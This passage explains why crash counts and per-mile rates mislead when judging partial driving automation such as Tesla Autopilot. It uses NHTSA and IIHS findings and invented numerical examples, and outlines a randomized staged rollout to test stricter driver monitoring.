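Tesla learns of many crashes automatically because its cars send it data. Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers filing claims. Ford collected data from its cars but learned of both BlueCruise crashes from outsiders. In its *Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports argued that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to find and report such crashes. The table illustrates the problem using two invented carmakers.

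| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Actual crashes | 500 | 100 |
| Share the company learns about | 80% | 20% |
| Reports filed | 400 | 20 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 50 | 100 |

Carmaker A files 20 times as many crash reports, although its cars crash half as often per mile. An order that requires companies to report only the crashes they know about can also penalize the companies that try hardest to find them.

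Tesla's count is also incomplete. Its cars need a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna to report a crash, and Tesla receives data largely for crashes in which an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device fired. NHTSA found from national data that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, and its review found Autopilot crashes missing from Tesla's data.

NHTSA concluded, however, that automatic reporting did not fully account for the difference between Tesla and other carmakers, so it examined how the crashes happened instead of relying on crash counts. It based its finding of a defect on a pattern of avoidable collisions, which would be a problem whatever the crash rate.

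The counts also cannot show a trend, because they rise with more cars, more assisted miles and more complete reporting, and fall when a revision narrows what companies must report.

### Crashes per mile

Dividing crashes by miles driven removes the effect of fleet size. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla published rates of one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.29 million miles without it, or about 5.5 times as many miles per crash with Autopilot.

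The two figures cover different kinds of driving, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer. Suppose that Teslas have one crash per 4 million miles on highways and one per million on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways, the Autopilot rate is one crash per 3.1 million miles. If 30 percent of miles driven without Autopilot are on highways, the rate without it is one per 1.3 million. The difference in roads alone would make Autopilot appear 2.4 times as safe.

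Under these assumptions, road type explains only part of Tesla's ratio. Some of the rest could come from when people use the system, since many drivers steer for themselves in heavy rain or difficult traffic, and some could be a real safety benefit. Tesla would have to publish its figures by road type, weather and time of day to show how much each contributes. It attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds before impact, a shorter window than the order's 30 seconds.

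Tesla's comparison with the average US car has further problems. Most cars on American roads are older than the typical Tesla and have weaker brakes or no emergency braking, and their drivers differ in age and income. The definition of a crash matters even more. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes, so any fleet would look more than five times as safe as it is if a company compared only its airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes.

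Studies that compare cars rather than moments of driving avoid some of this. In July 2024, the IIHS reported that research on BMW and Nissan models, including its researcher Jessica Cicchino's study of police-reported crashes, had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Earlier IIHS research credited automatic emergency braking with cutting rear-end crashes by about half, so the method can detect a large effect.

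The comparison includes all of a car's driving, whether or not the system was on, so a small effect is hard to find. If owners used partial automation for 10 percent of their miles and it cut crashes by 30 percent during those miles, the car's total would fall by only about 3 percent. An equal increase in crashes would be just as hard to detect. Buyers who pay for the system may also drive differently from those who don't. Researchers can check for this on slow local roads, where drivers rarely use the system. If the equipped cars crash less often there too, something else must explain the difference.

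The IIHS research tests whether partial automation as a whole makes cars safer. Cars with partial automation might still be safer with strict monitoring than with weak monitoring, but the BMW and Nissan results do not address that.

### A study that could isolate monitoring

To measure the effect of monitoring, a carmaker would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the system the same. It could randomly assign cars to two groups and use a software update to give one group a stricter rule, such as a warning when short glances away from the road add up. Randomization would balance the groups on roads, drivers and car age, the differences that undermine Tesla's published figures.

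A study of whether stricter monitoring reduces crashes would have to count each car's crashes over all its miles, including those driven by hand. In an invented example, 90 careful drivers crash at a rate of once per 10 million miles with the system on, and 10 careless drivers crash at a rate of 10 times per 10 million miles. If they all use the system for the same distance, the average is 1.9 crashes per 10 million miles. If a stricter rule suspends the careless drivers, the crash rate with the system on falls to 1, although nobody has become more attentive. The careless drivers now steer by hand, and may crash more or less often than before.

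Crashes are rare, so a study comparing crash rates needs a large fleet. If it compared two groups with equal mileage, it would need about 70 crashes in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved crash rate, and about 640 to have the same chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction. NHTSA counted 68 Tesla collisions with something ahead in the last year it analyzed. At that rate, a study comparing Teslas before and after the recall could detect a halving with less than a year of data from each period, but would need about five years from each to detect a 20 percent reduction. It could get an answer sooner by also counting emergency-braking activations and very late driver braking, as long as these predict crashes.

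If the carmaker already believes the stricter rule is safer, randomly assigning some cars to go without it raises an ethical objection. A staged release partly meets this objection because every car eventually gets the new rule. The carmaker chooses the order at random and compares the updated cars with those still waiting.

Cars received Tesla's 2023 recall update at different times, so the weekly mileage that NHTSA requested would allow a comparison between updated cars and those still waiting. The order was not random, though, and may have depended on a car's hardware or on how soon its owner installed the update. Tesla was also changing other parts of the software in the same period. An analyst could reduce these problems by comparing cars with the same hardware in the same week and checking whether the two groups had crashed equally often before the update.
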